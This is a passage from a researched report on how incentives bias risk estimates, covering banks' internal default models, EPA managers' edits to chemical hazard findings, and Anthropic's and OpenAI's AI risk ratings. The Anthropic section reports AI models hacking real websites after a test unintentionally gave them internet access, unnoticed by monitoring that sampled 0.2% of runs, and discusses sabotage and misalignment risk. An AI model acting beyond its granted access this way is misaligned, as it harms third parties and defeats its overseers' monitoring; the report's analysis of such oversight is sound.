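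Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of default probability. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower on average, a tenth of the median estimate for a loan (0.7%). Across loan portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point.

A gap like that can change how much capital a bank needs. By the researchers' calculation, reducing a default probability from 1.5% to 0.8% makes a typical $100 million loan count as $75 million of risk instead of $90 million. With a capital requirement of 8%, the bank needs $6 million of capital instead of $7.2 million. The researchers wrote in their 2014 paper that the bias could change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by as much as 33%, while slides presenting the research give a maximum of 20%.

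Plosser and Santos checked several other explanations for low estimates from banks with little capital. Incompetent banks should make some estimates too high and others too low. Banks that worry less about risk should give low estimates all the time, but the researchers found that the same bank's estimates were lower when its capital was lower.

Selection was harder to rule out. A bank may join only the loans it happens to view optimistically, just as a client may pick the contractor who happened to bid too low. The researchers therefore looked at banks that had arranged the loans themselves, which have other reasons to take part, such as fees and their relationship with the borrower. The link with capital was even stronger in new loans of this kind. It was also stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, which outsiders know less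 about.

The most telling check compared the reported probabilities with the interest rates banks charged. A bank that believes a borrower is risky should charge more, whatever it tells the regulator. Among banks with little capital, the reported probabilities explained less of the interest charged, so their lending staff seem to have used information that was missing from the official estimates. The anchored software estimators, by contrast, probably had no second, more honest number in mind. The published version of *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) still reports both results.

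The method can't detect a bias that all the banks share. If every bank halved its estimates, the median would halve too and no bank would stand out. Banks that know they are being compared may also start reporting whatever they expect the others to report. Some banks in the sample were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their official capital, although they already had reason to settle on a favourable model.

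Finding a shared bias requires comparing the estimates with actual defaults. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig did this in Germany, where banks moved their loans to internal models in stages. According to Plosser and Santos, the study used companies with at least two loans at the same bank, one whose capital requirement came from the bank's model and one still under the standard rules. The banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans under their models, yet those loans defaulted more often. In a 2016 version of their paper, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn and colleagues estimated that the models understated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The banks charged higher interest on the loans under the models, so they seem to have known that these loans were riskier.

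This evidence is stronger than the JPMorgan emails on whether incentives lower banks' estimates in general, but it can't show that any particular person lowered an estimate. A bank could produce the whole pattern by choosing the most favourable of several reasonable options each time it updated a model.

### Floors on the models' results

Regulators responded partly by limiting how far a bank can lower its reported risk by using its own models. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, agreed on an output floor, which keeps a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard formulas would give. If the formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion.

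The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025. It is 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain has scheduled its version to start in January 2027. In the United States, large banks already had to meet the standard formula's requirement in full if it was higher than the one their models produced. American regulators proposed a new package of capital rules for banks of all sizes on 19 March 2026, according to a post on Columbia Law School's blog.

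A floor works without anyone having to prove a motive or find a spreadsheet error, but it is crude. A bank whose unbiased estimate is $80 billion can still lower it to $72.5 billion and hold less capital, while a bank whose loans are unusually safe must hold more than it needs. A bank already at the floor can't reduce its required capital by making safer loans if the standard formula treats them the same as risky ones. The floor also applies only to the capital calculation, so a trading office could still replace the model behind its own internal limit, as JPMorgan's did.

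## The US Environmental Protection Agency: disputed hazard findings on new chemicals

A company that wants to make or import a new chemical in the United States must first notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reviews the chemical under the Toxic Substances Control Act. In 2021 four EPA scientists alleged that their managers had been removing hazard findings from these reviews. The managers edited individual findings, whereas JPMorgan's staff had replaced a whole model. Enough drafts and emails are public to follow some of the edits.

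### How the agency reviews a new chemical

The company's notice often includes few or no toxicity studies, so an EPA scientist called a human health assessor looks for an analogue, an existing chemical with a similar structure that someone has already tested on animals. The assessor uses the animal study to set a "point of departure", usually the lowest dose that harmed the animals. Colleagues estimate how much of the new chemical people will be exposed to.

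The choice of analogue can determine whether a chemical passes. Suppose workers would absorb 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, and the agency wants the point of departure to be at least 100 times that dose. If one plausible analogue harmed rats at 10 milligrams and another only at 330, the chemical would fail if the agency used the first and pass if it used the second. The agency had no written guidance on choosing analogues, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024), one of five reports with that title by the agency's independent watchdog.

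The law gives the EPA 90 days to review a new chemical. During the disputed period, the deputy director of the Office of Pollution Prevention and Toxics approved the final decisions. She and a senior science adviser also edited the assessments beforehand, although neither supervised the assessors.

Before deciding on a new chemical, the EPA tells the company its tentative conclusion, which the company can dispute. The EPA must consider whatever the company sends, however late. An average case goes through two or three rounds. Companies have good reason to contest a hazard finding, because it can lead to restrictions on the chemical's use and to a warning on its safety data sheet, which employers must make available to workers. Managers told the Inspector General that disputed assessments took longer, and one said that finding fewer hazards made a case go faster.

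Until 2016 the division fully assessed only about a fifth of new chemicals. Congress then required it to fully assess every one within the same deadline, but the division got no extra staff. A backlog built up, and political appointees pressed managers to clear it. One person responsible for the work described them as "pushing us like animals in a farm".

### What the scientists disclosed

Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government whistleblowers, filed the four scientists' complaint with the Inspector General in June 2021. PEER said in *EPA Risk Assessments Doctored to Mask Hazards* (2021) that managers had deleted mentions of possible harms such as cancer and damage to unborn children, rewritten conclusions, and passed assessments to inexperienced staff who would agree to the changes.

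The scientists told The Intercept (2021) that one of them, Martin Phillips, had found that an ingredient of a cleaning product caused miscarriages and birth defects in rats. The day after he finished, a company representative who had recently worked in the same EPA division met his supervisor and several colleagues. A day later, someone uploaded a new assessment without those findings. When Phillips complained, the agency restored some of the information, but the warning never reached the safety data sheet.

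In another case, Phillips calculated that exposure would be more than 15,000 times the agency's safety limit. The manufacturer had sent no studies, so he had used standard toxicity values for that class of chemicals, as the agency's written guidance required. A later assessment found only a slight risk that protective gear could control. Phillips summed up the new advice as "you just need to wear a dust mask". A dust mask reduces exposure by roughly a factor of ten, so nearly all of the change must have come from different assumptions about the chemical or its use. New data could justify different assumptions, since standard values may be far too cautious for a particular chemical, but Phillips mentions none.

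Sarah Gallagher said that a former supervisor had another scientist replace the analogue she had chosen for one chemical with a less toxic analogue. She estimated that the change understated the risk 33-fold. Elyse Osterweil was reviewing a chemical that had left some rats comatose and killed others after a single dose. She said her supervisor told her to look at the data again, because "maybe the hazards will go away". By her account, the supervisor made clear what the recheck should find, which goes beyond a normal request to recheck a study.

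These are the scientists' own accounts, though they supplied dozens of internal emails and other documents to support them. PEER also said that every altered assessment had become less protective. That doesn't show how often managers made an assessment more protective, because scientists complaining about deleted hazards had no reason to collect such cases.

In The Intercept (2022), whistleblowers described a subtler practice, in which managers allegedly used a chemical's corrosiveness as a reason not to assess whether it might also cause cancer or miscarriage. In some cases, staff had already calculated significant risks, and somebody later deleted the calculations. Like JPMorgan's new model, such a rule lowers the estimated risk by changing the method of assessment.

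### The study in peanut oil

The best-documented edit concerns a chemical that the Inspector General's reports don't name. The body breaks it down into another substance, a metabolite, which harmed reproduction in a study. In the first draft, the assessor therefore classified the new chemical as toxic to reproduction, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General.

There was also a reassuring study of an analogue, but the assessor rejected it because the researchers had given the animals the analogue in arachis (peanut) oil. The oil and the analogue were both esters, which the same enzymes break down. Enzymes breaking down the oil might have left some of the analogue intact. The animals would then have produced less of the harmful metabolite, and the analogue would have looked safer than it was.

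On 31 January 2020 the deputy director sent back an edited draft and called the original "disappointing". She asked why the assessor had not used the study in oil, and suspected that the assessor had picked the metabolite because it gave an extremely cautious result. The company objected to the classification in February. In March a second assessor took over what appears to be the same case and agreed with the first assessor. The second assessor's supervisor suggested ways to strengthen the argument, and in June the agency sent the company a memo defending the finding, according to another report by the EPA Office of Inspector General.

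The company disputed the memo in July. On a call that month, the senior science adviser said the company was raising "valid points", and in August he told it that the EPA would remove the warning about reproduction. The final assessment, completed in February 2021 after more than a year of review, relied on the study in oil.

The evidence is mixed on whether the agency changed its finding because it had learned something or because it was under pressure. The managers had a scientific reason, and the adviser later testified that he did not think the oil could have hidden the toxicity. The deputy director also raised her objection before the company raised its own, so she was not just repeating the company's view. But the first assessor already knew about the study in oil and had explained why it might be misleading. The Inspector General describes letters, calls and meetings over the following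 months, but no new experiment. Testing the chemical without the oil might have settled the matter. Instead, the agency changed its finding based on a judgement that two of its assessors rejected, after a company with money at stake had pressed for the change.

The managers had a better argument in a similar dispute the same year. An assessor had inferred from an analogue that a chemical could harm unborn children, although studies of the chemical itself showed little or no such effect. The assessor dismissed those studies because they had also used an oil. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, a manager asked in capital letters why the assessor needed a poor study when there was so much data on the chemical itself. Direct tests are normally better evidence than an analogue, unless the oil did hide the harm. The final version used one of the studies the assessor had dismissed.

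### An edit without a public reason

The first draft of the EPA's assessment of a paint containing PCBTF, a solvent that causes cancer, listed its health hazards. The whistleblowers say the deputy director revised a later version, in which those hazards are struck out. The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Identities of Three EPA Officials Who Downplayed Chemical Hazards* (2022) includes an image of part of the document and quotes the new conclusion as "EPA did not identify risk", but the image caption has "a hazard" instead of "risk".

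A hazard is a harm that a chemical can cause, while risk also depends on exposure. Someone could accept that PCBTF causes cancer and still argue that painters would breathe in too little of it to matter. It would be much harder to defend saying that the agency had found no hazard when its own scientist had just listed several. The EPA's press office said the managers could not comment during the investigation, so we don't know their reason.

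A recording broadcast by The Intercept (2021) suggests that some managers wanted to make such changes easier. In it, an EPA manager asks a software consultant for a button that would let chosen people "override everything" and turn an item green. A review system may need a way to settle disputes, but an override should keep the original finding and record who changed it and why. According to PEER, staff had instead overwritten many of the altered assessments.

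### Were the first findings too cautious?

The managers thought the assessors were too cautious. The deputy director complained that they were "trying to indict every chemical" and that poorly supported conclusions hurt the division's credibility. One witness testified that the assessors who complained often chose analogues with low points of departure. Always picking the most toxic of several suitable analogues overstates the danger. An overcautious finding can also keep customers using an older product that may be worse.

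But a company that proposes the least toxic analogue biases the result toward a finding of low hazard, and the company also had more chances to get its choice adopted. Suppose the EPA correctly finds a hazard in 100 chemicals, and each round of objections has a 10% chance of making it wrongly drop each finding. After three rounds, about 73 findings would remain. Companies have no reason to object when the agency wrongly calls a chemical safe, so those mistakes don't get the same scrutiny. Even a manager who wanted only to finish cases on time, and not to help industry, would have had a reason to drop disputed hazard findings.

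In a 2021 statement, PEER said that the EPA had not prohibited any new chemicals between 2016 and July 2021. That is not enough to show how cautious the agency was, because the EPA often restricts chemicals through agreements with the companies and could have limited the use of many without banning any.

Assessors sometimes won these disputes. In 2020, managers asked an assessor to base an assessment on an earlier one, which would have meant recording harm to a fetus as harm to the mother. The assessor objected, and scientists and managers agreed with the assessor at a meeting. But the science adviser then emailed that they should let the assessor write it up and "build the record of" the assessor's performance. Gallagher appears to have described this dispute to The Intercept. She said the agency reassigned her a month after she refused to make the change, but the Inspector General found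 that the scientist in this case had asked for the move.

### What the Inspector General decided

The EPA's Inspector General published the five reports in September 2024, covering the four scientists and a fifth who had also complained. The names are blacked out, but Phillips, Gallagher and the toxicologist William Irwin confirmed to ProPublica that the investigations concerned their complaints. The Inspector General concluded that managers had violated the agency's Scientific Integrity Policy by retaliating against three of the five for their scientific disagreements, and that in one of these cases they had also violated the Whistleblower Protection Act.

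Investigators first asked whether a scientist's dissent or complaints could have contributed to a decision about their job. If so, they upheld the complaint unless there was "clear and convincing evidence" that the agency would have made the same decision anyway. At this second step the burden of proof was on the EPA. These are the decisions that reached it:

| Report | Retaliation substantiated | Not substantiated |
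|---|---|---|
| 24-N-0061 | Lower rating for work on new chemicals; transfer to another division | Rejection for a temporary post |
| 24-N-0063 | Lower performance rating; no cash or time-off award | Rejection for another post |
| 24-N-0065 | Lower performance rating | Transfer to another division |
| 24-N-0062 | None | Six decisions, including two ratings and a refusal of leave |
| 24-N-0064 | None | Withheld promotion |

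The lower rating in the first row was the violation of the Whistleblower Protection Act. The law requires the head of the agency to propose suspending the responsible supervisor for at least three days. The integrity policy doesn't specify whether this penalty also applies to people who violate only the policy.

None of the five reports establishes who was right about the chemicals. The Inspector General had also been looking into the altered assessments but seems not to have published any findings on them.

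According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, a supervisor criticized in two of the reports replied that the ratings reflected missed deadlines and other performance measures, and that the agency had no guidance on handling scientific dissent when the rating period ended. The point about guidance is fair, but the one about performance is weaker, because in one case the supervisor's own written comments blamed the delays on "differences of opinion". The supervisor also testified that the rating might have been different if someone had said to disregard such disagreements. In another case, a supervisor said that some of the scientist's work was late for unrelated reasons but could not document any examples.

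Judging staff by deadlines can therefore punish dissent even if nobody intends it. Every objection added a round of edits, and the agency had no procedure for ending disagreements. The assessors worked for the agency that had to meet the deadline, a company was waiting to sell its product, and managers feared for their own evaluations if the backlog did not shrink. An AI company with a finished model and a planned release date can put its assessors in much the same position, as a later section on OpenAI describes.

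### The dissent procedure since 2020

The EPA published guidance on expressing and resolving scientific disagreements in October 2020, after most of the disputes. It covers staff who work on the science behind a decision and disagree about data, interpretations or conclusions, but not those who only dislike a policy. The agency later gave managers some reason to consider more than speed. It made respect for its integrity policy part of supervisors' own performance standards, according to EPA's *What's New in Scientific Integrity?*

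On 16 January 2025 the EPA issued a stronger scientific integrity policy, which included a thorough process for submitting differing scientific opinions, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Under President Trump's Direction, Scientific Protections Are Disappearing at Record Speed* (2025). In May President Trump ordered agencies to return to the integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021, and by 21 August the EPA had dropped the new policy (Bravender and Reilly, *EPA deletes Biden-era scientific integrity policy*, 2025).

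The EPA's 2012 policy was in force on Trump's cut-off date. It already protected staff who disagreed about science, but managers broke it in 2020, so restoring it doesn't by itself solve the problem. Trump's order puts a "senior appointee" in charge of enforcement at each agency, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. At the EPA in 2020, some of the pressure to finish cases faster came from political appointees.

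The EPA also announced in March 2025 that it planned to eliminate its Office of Research and Development. *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us* (Minovi, 2026) describes the office as the agency's hub of independent research. A different office reviews new chemicals, but its assessors would have fewer colleagues outside their own management to ask for a second opinion if the research office closed.

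## Anthropic: a staff survey, its follow-up questions and a later upward revision

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. Five of the employees had initially given answers suggesting that it could. Anthropic contacted those five again, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model had reached that level. Much of what we know about the survey comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviewed Anthropic's evidence.

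Six months later Anthropic revised two of its February risk ratings upward, which is rare among the cases in this report.

### Why the ruling came down to opinion

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, then had a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, because such models could speed up AI development until people could no longer assess new risks in time. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to report the most immediate dangers of the model pursuing unintended goals and explain how it had reduced them. The ruling mattered less in the short term because the company had already promised such a report for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic (2026)).

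Anthropic had automated tests for this question, but the model had become too good for most of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists the results. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems on average. It scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research set, and 0.613 on another. A score below 0.6 on that second set would have been grounds for ruling out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. The 0.6 threshold was the test designer's judgement, and a score above it did not show that the model could do the job, only that the test could no longer rule this out.

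In the update log, Anthropic conceded that ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### What the survey asked

Anthropic asked staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tooling could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff pointed out that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organization to set priorities. They also estimated how much it increased their productivity, with answers ranging from 30% to 700% and a median of 100%.

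METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the questionnaire in more detail. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a stricter set of safeguards). Staff were told at the start that their answers were a main input for "ruling out or in ASL-4". The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it was fair to mention the survey's purpose, but said the wording could make staff somewhat more likely to understate the model's capabilities, much as a client's number sways a software estimate.

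METR had a bigger problem with the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees privately put the chance that the model could replace a researcher at 45% or at 1%. The question therefore could not show that such capabilities were very unlikely, yet Anthropic justified its "very low" rating by the model's limited capabilities. The risk of catastrophe might still be very low even if the chance were 45%, because a catastrophe would require much more to go wrong.

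Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, but this one deliberately included staff from general research channels and infrastructure roles. That gives a better picture of how much the model helps a typical employee, but the heaviest users may be better judges of what the model could do with three months of better tooling. METR was especially doubtful that people could judge this about a model they had not used much. Some respondents had also done part of their work with pre-final versions of the model.

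### Asking five people again

Five respondents did not choose "unlikely" at first, and Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages. Anthropic later explained that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Checking whether someone has misread a question is normal, but Anthropic didn't ask the other 11, who could also have misread it, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the one Anthropic meant.

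Re-asking only one side can't raise the count on that side, even if nobody is pressed. Suppose that anyone who is asked again, in a perfectly neutral way, has a one in five chance of switching:

| | Another answer | "Unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 11 |
| Expected after re-asking only the five | 4 | 12 |
| Expected after re-asking all 16 | 6.2 | 9.8 |

If Anthropic asks everyone again, it should expect the number who think the model might do the job to rise, because 11 people could switch to that view and only five could switch away from it. If it asks only those five again, the number can only stay the same or fall. Similarly, JPMorgan's division error survived because people rarely recheck a result they are happy with.

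Random changes of mind don't explain everything, though. If each of the five respondents had a one in five chance of switching, the chance that at least four would switch is less than 1%. So either they had misunderstood the question, or something in the conversation led them to change their answers. Misunderstanding is the more innocent explanation, but if nearly a third of the sample misunderstood the question, the other 11 answers needed checking too.

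METR found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It classed the follow-up as a minor issue, noting that employees may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. The evidence of pressure is much weaker than in the EPA case, where a scientist said her supervisor had told her what the recheck should find.

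METR was more concerned about how Anthropic had counted the answers. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them among those who did not think the model met the threshold. In METR's more accurate version, 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR (2026) says in its summary of the original review that Anthropic miscounted a missing response as a negative one.

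The published report also left out the word "modest". The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tooling, so the omission made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

The count therefore fell from five to zero, possibly with one answer missing. In the follow-up, Anthropic learned something about what the respondents had meant but did not run a new test of the model.

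### Right answer, inadequate evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely on that evidence alone.

Two of METR's objections went beyond the survey. First, Anthropic had used AI research as an early indicator for every other field, assuming that models would automate it before fields such as weapons research. METR thought this assumption was probably true but that Anthropic should have argued for it. Second, Anthropic had focused on ruling out full automation, but progress could also become dangerously fast if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

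METR was persuaded mostly by evidence from elsewhere: its own test results for the model, and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field. This evidence supports the February rating, but most of it did not exist until after the release, so it wouldn't have helped anyone decide whether to release the model. METR (2026) had made a similar point in its review of the companion report on sabotage, meaning a model deliberately undermining the organization that uses it. It agreed that this risk was "very low but not negligible", found several supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use.

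Anthropic probably got the answer right, but its survey would probably have given the same answer if 16 employees had each thought there was a 40% chance that the model could do the job.

### Five versions of the rules in five months

Two weeks after conceding that the entry-level threshold was getting hard to rule out, Anthropic rewrote the whole framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the original policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the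 pace.

The rewrite drops the entry-level threshold. Another threshold partly replaces it, so the removal loosens the rules less than it appears to. This other threshold covers models that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, and it calls for a strong argument that they won't. Anthropic acknowledged in its February report that some of its models had already crossed this threshold.

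It then changed the remaining thresholds three times:

| Version | Threshold wording | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | AI research: a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1, 2 April | AI research: models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help | Readers found the old wording ambiguous |
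| 3.3, 26 May | New biological or chemical weapons: models could substitute for scarce experts, where the old wording was "significantly help" attackers | To track the threat of concern better |
| 3.4, 8 July | AI research: progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much | Steady progress is not runaway progress |

Version 3.2 changed only the oversight rules.

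Anthropic called the April changes minor. They addressed an ambiguity in the word "doubling", which could refer either to the pace of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic meant the pace. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the exact wording, and the later changelog describes the same revision as mostly clarification with "some substantive changes".

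To illustrate the July change, suppose that AI capabilities used to improve by at most 10 points a year. Without AI tools, progress would now have slowed to 5 points because the easy discoveries are gone, but the tools bring it back up to 10. This doubling can meet the threshold under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4, which would require progress to reach 20 points.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives as its reason that the threshold is supposed to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, with AI building better AI ever faster. If AI is only making up for a slowdown, the trend may well continue at a steady pace. The argument is sensible, and Version 3.0 had also measured progress against a historical period, so 3.4 looks like much less of a loosening when compared with 3.0 than with 3.1. But the July version also tightened another condition by requiring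 that continued progress seem "likely to lead" to further acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it "could".

The timing of the May change to the weapons threshold is harder to defend. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new biological or chemical weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August the company said its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. They would have come much closer to meeting the old one, which used the words "significantly help". One part of the threshold did become stricter, since it now includes weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, while the old wording covered only those that could do far more.

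The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new AI research wording acceptable, though harder to parse, and worries that the weapons threshold now covers only one route to disaster. He expects any leading lab whose model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or find some other way around it. He thinks the bar for changing such commitments when a model is close to a threshold should be much higher than it is, because their point was to agree in advance on what would happen.

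*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends such revisions. It argues that readers should judge each change on its merits, and that companies shouldn't overturn a good policy for bad reasons but also shouldn't be afraid to revise one that isn't working.

Both positions have some merit, and the timing doesn't settle the matter. A company has the strongest motive to loosen a threshold when its models are getting close to it, but that is also when its staff first have to apply the definition and discover that it is vague. A simple precaution would be for the company to publish its verdict under both the old and the new wording for a while, just as a bank can run two risk models side by side. Anthropic came close to doing this for weapons when it disclosed that its models may provide significant help.

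### The ratings go up

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its next risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July. The report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act on goals or in ways their developers would reject) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In February, the full wording for the corresponding sabotage risk had been "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

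Anthropic found those three incidents when it reviewed 141,006 runs from its old tests, and Rep. Casar's office pressed the company in a follow-up letter (2026) on whether there were others. Mowshowitz describes the three incidents as cases of models hacking real websites after a test unintentionally gave them internet access, and points out that Anthropic hadn't noticed until events at OpenAI prompted the review. All three happened in a part of the company's AI use where monitoring sampled only 0.2%, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If each incident was a single transcript and the sampling was random, the chance of catching at least one was about 0.6%.

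The report's argument on misalignment is the most formal of its risk arguments, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes. It divides the danger into three kinds: misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. The total risk is then

risk = Σ (probability × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

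summed over the three kinds. Anthropic argued that each term was small, partly because its models are bad at hiding what they are doing. By its own reckoning the arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty.

It can be right to raise a rating only because of uncertainty. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the company's argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. Someone who fully trusts the argument should estimate 0.1%, but someone with a 10% doubt about it should estimate 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, which is nearly six times as much. The Next Web describes the higher rating as reflecting uncertainty rather than new evidence, but the incidents were also evidence, because they showed that monitoring could miss serious misbehaviour, which bears on the last factor in the formula. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could measure the factors,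 and would have chosen "low" even while accepting nearly all of Anthropic's claims.

### Eleven months without filters

The second upward revision concerned past risk. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so finding suspicious conversations later would require going back to the raw transcripts. Many of the firms that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even the less skilled kind of attacker.

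Anthropic then had one of its models search every message that people had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger. That seems reasonable, but it relies on a model's ability to spot dangerous conversations. Anthropic had also thought that an attacker could probably have been hired as a tester.

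The February risk report had listed the filters as a safeguard while they were off on these platforms. Anthropic now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

As far as the public record shows, this was an honest mistake. Anthropic's assessors seem not to have known about the gap, unlike the American command in Saigon in 1967, which knew it was leaving irregulars out of its count. The rating was still too low, and METR's review could not have caught it because it did not cover the sections on biological weapons.

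### Does raising a rating rule out drift?

In August, Anthropic raised one rating even though it believed its arguments supported the lower one, and it later corrected another. An organization whose estimates only drift downward would not have done this. Anthropic also published embarrassing details that it did not have to disclose, which is why Mowshowitz came to think moderately better of the company.

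But Anthropic had already summed up all its main risks as "low" in February and concluded that this justified continuing to develop and deploy AI. Raising a rating from "very low" to "low" did not change that conclusion, and Axios reports that the company was not slowing development broadly. Crossing the AI research threshold would matter more, since it can trigger a compulsory outside review and, in some competitive situations, a delay. Someone looking for drift should therefore pay more attention to the thresholds than to the ratings.

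Anthropic also faced outside pressure to raise the rating. By August the cybersecurity incidents were public and a congressman was asking about them, so leaving the rating at "very low" would have been hard to explain. "Low" may still be right, but the increase is weak evidence of how the company would treat a worrying result that only its own staff knew about.

We also can't test whether the revisions average out to zero, because that requires numbers, and Anthropic wrote in February that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood for the risks from automated research. The two upward revisions were on a scale of words, so we can't weigh them against the fall in the survey count from five to zero.

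By August, the evidence about automated research itself had become weaker. Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's production systems. The company said that its research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. An unreleased internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It had faced the same problem in February, when it turned to the 16 employees.

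The August report contains some direct evidence of how the company handled disagreement. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check whether a draft of the report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. Its review called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful, and disclosed that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The review acknowledged that a Claude model assessing a report on Claude models is hardly independent, but it also criticized one part of the report as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic told readers that the criticism was fair and would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but published the report without doing so.

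## OpenAI: a lowered risk rating, hurried testing and a cancelled release

OpenAI reportedly lowered a risk rating for its GPT-5 model in autumn 2025, while employees were still finding answers from the model that worried them. A year later it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in its own safety tests. At Anthropic, METR could read the staff questionnaire and publish its objections, but much of what the public knows about OpenAI's decisions comes from newspapers that spoke to unnamed employees. Their accounts leave out some of the facts needed to tell whether OpenAI's estimates changed because of pressure or new evidence.

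### Which GPT-5 rating came down

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A High rating triggers extra safeguards. In June 2025, OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level, according to *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding* (Nolan, 2025). In July it gave the rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, acknowledged that the company couldn't be sure the model would help a novice that much, but he thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

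OpenAI took the same approach in its *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025. It treated gpt-5-thinking, the slower of GPT-5's two main models, as High, while conceding that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. When OpenAI announced that decision, it did not mention gpt-5-main, the faster model that answered most questions.

The test results were ambiguous. SecureBio, an outside tester, found gpt-5-thinking about as capable as o3, which OpenAI had not rated High. On one virology test, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%, while human experts averaged 22.6% on questions matched to their expertise. If o3 was rated correctly, gpt-5-thinking probably belonged below the High threshold too. But the results could equally mean that OpenAI had rated o3 too low.

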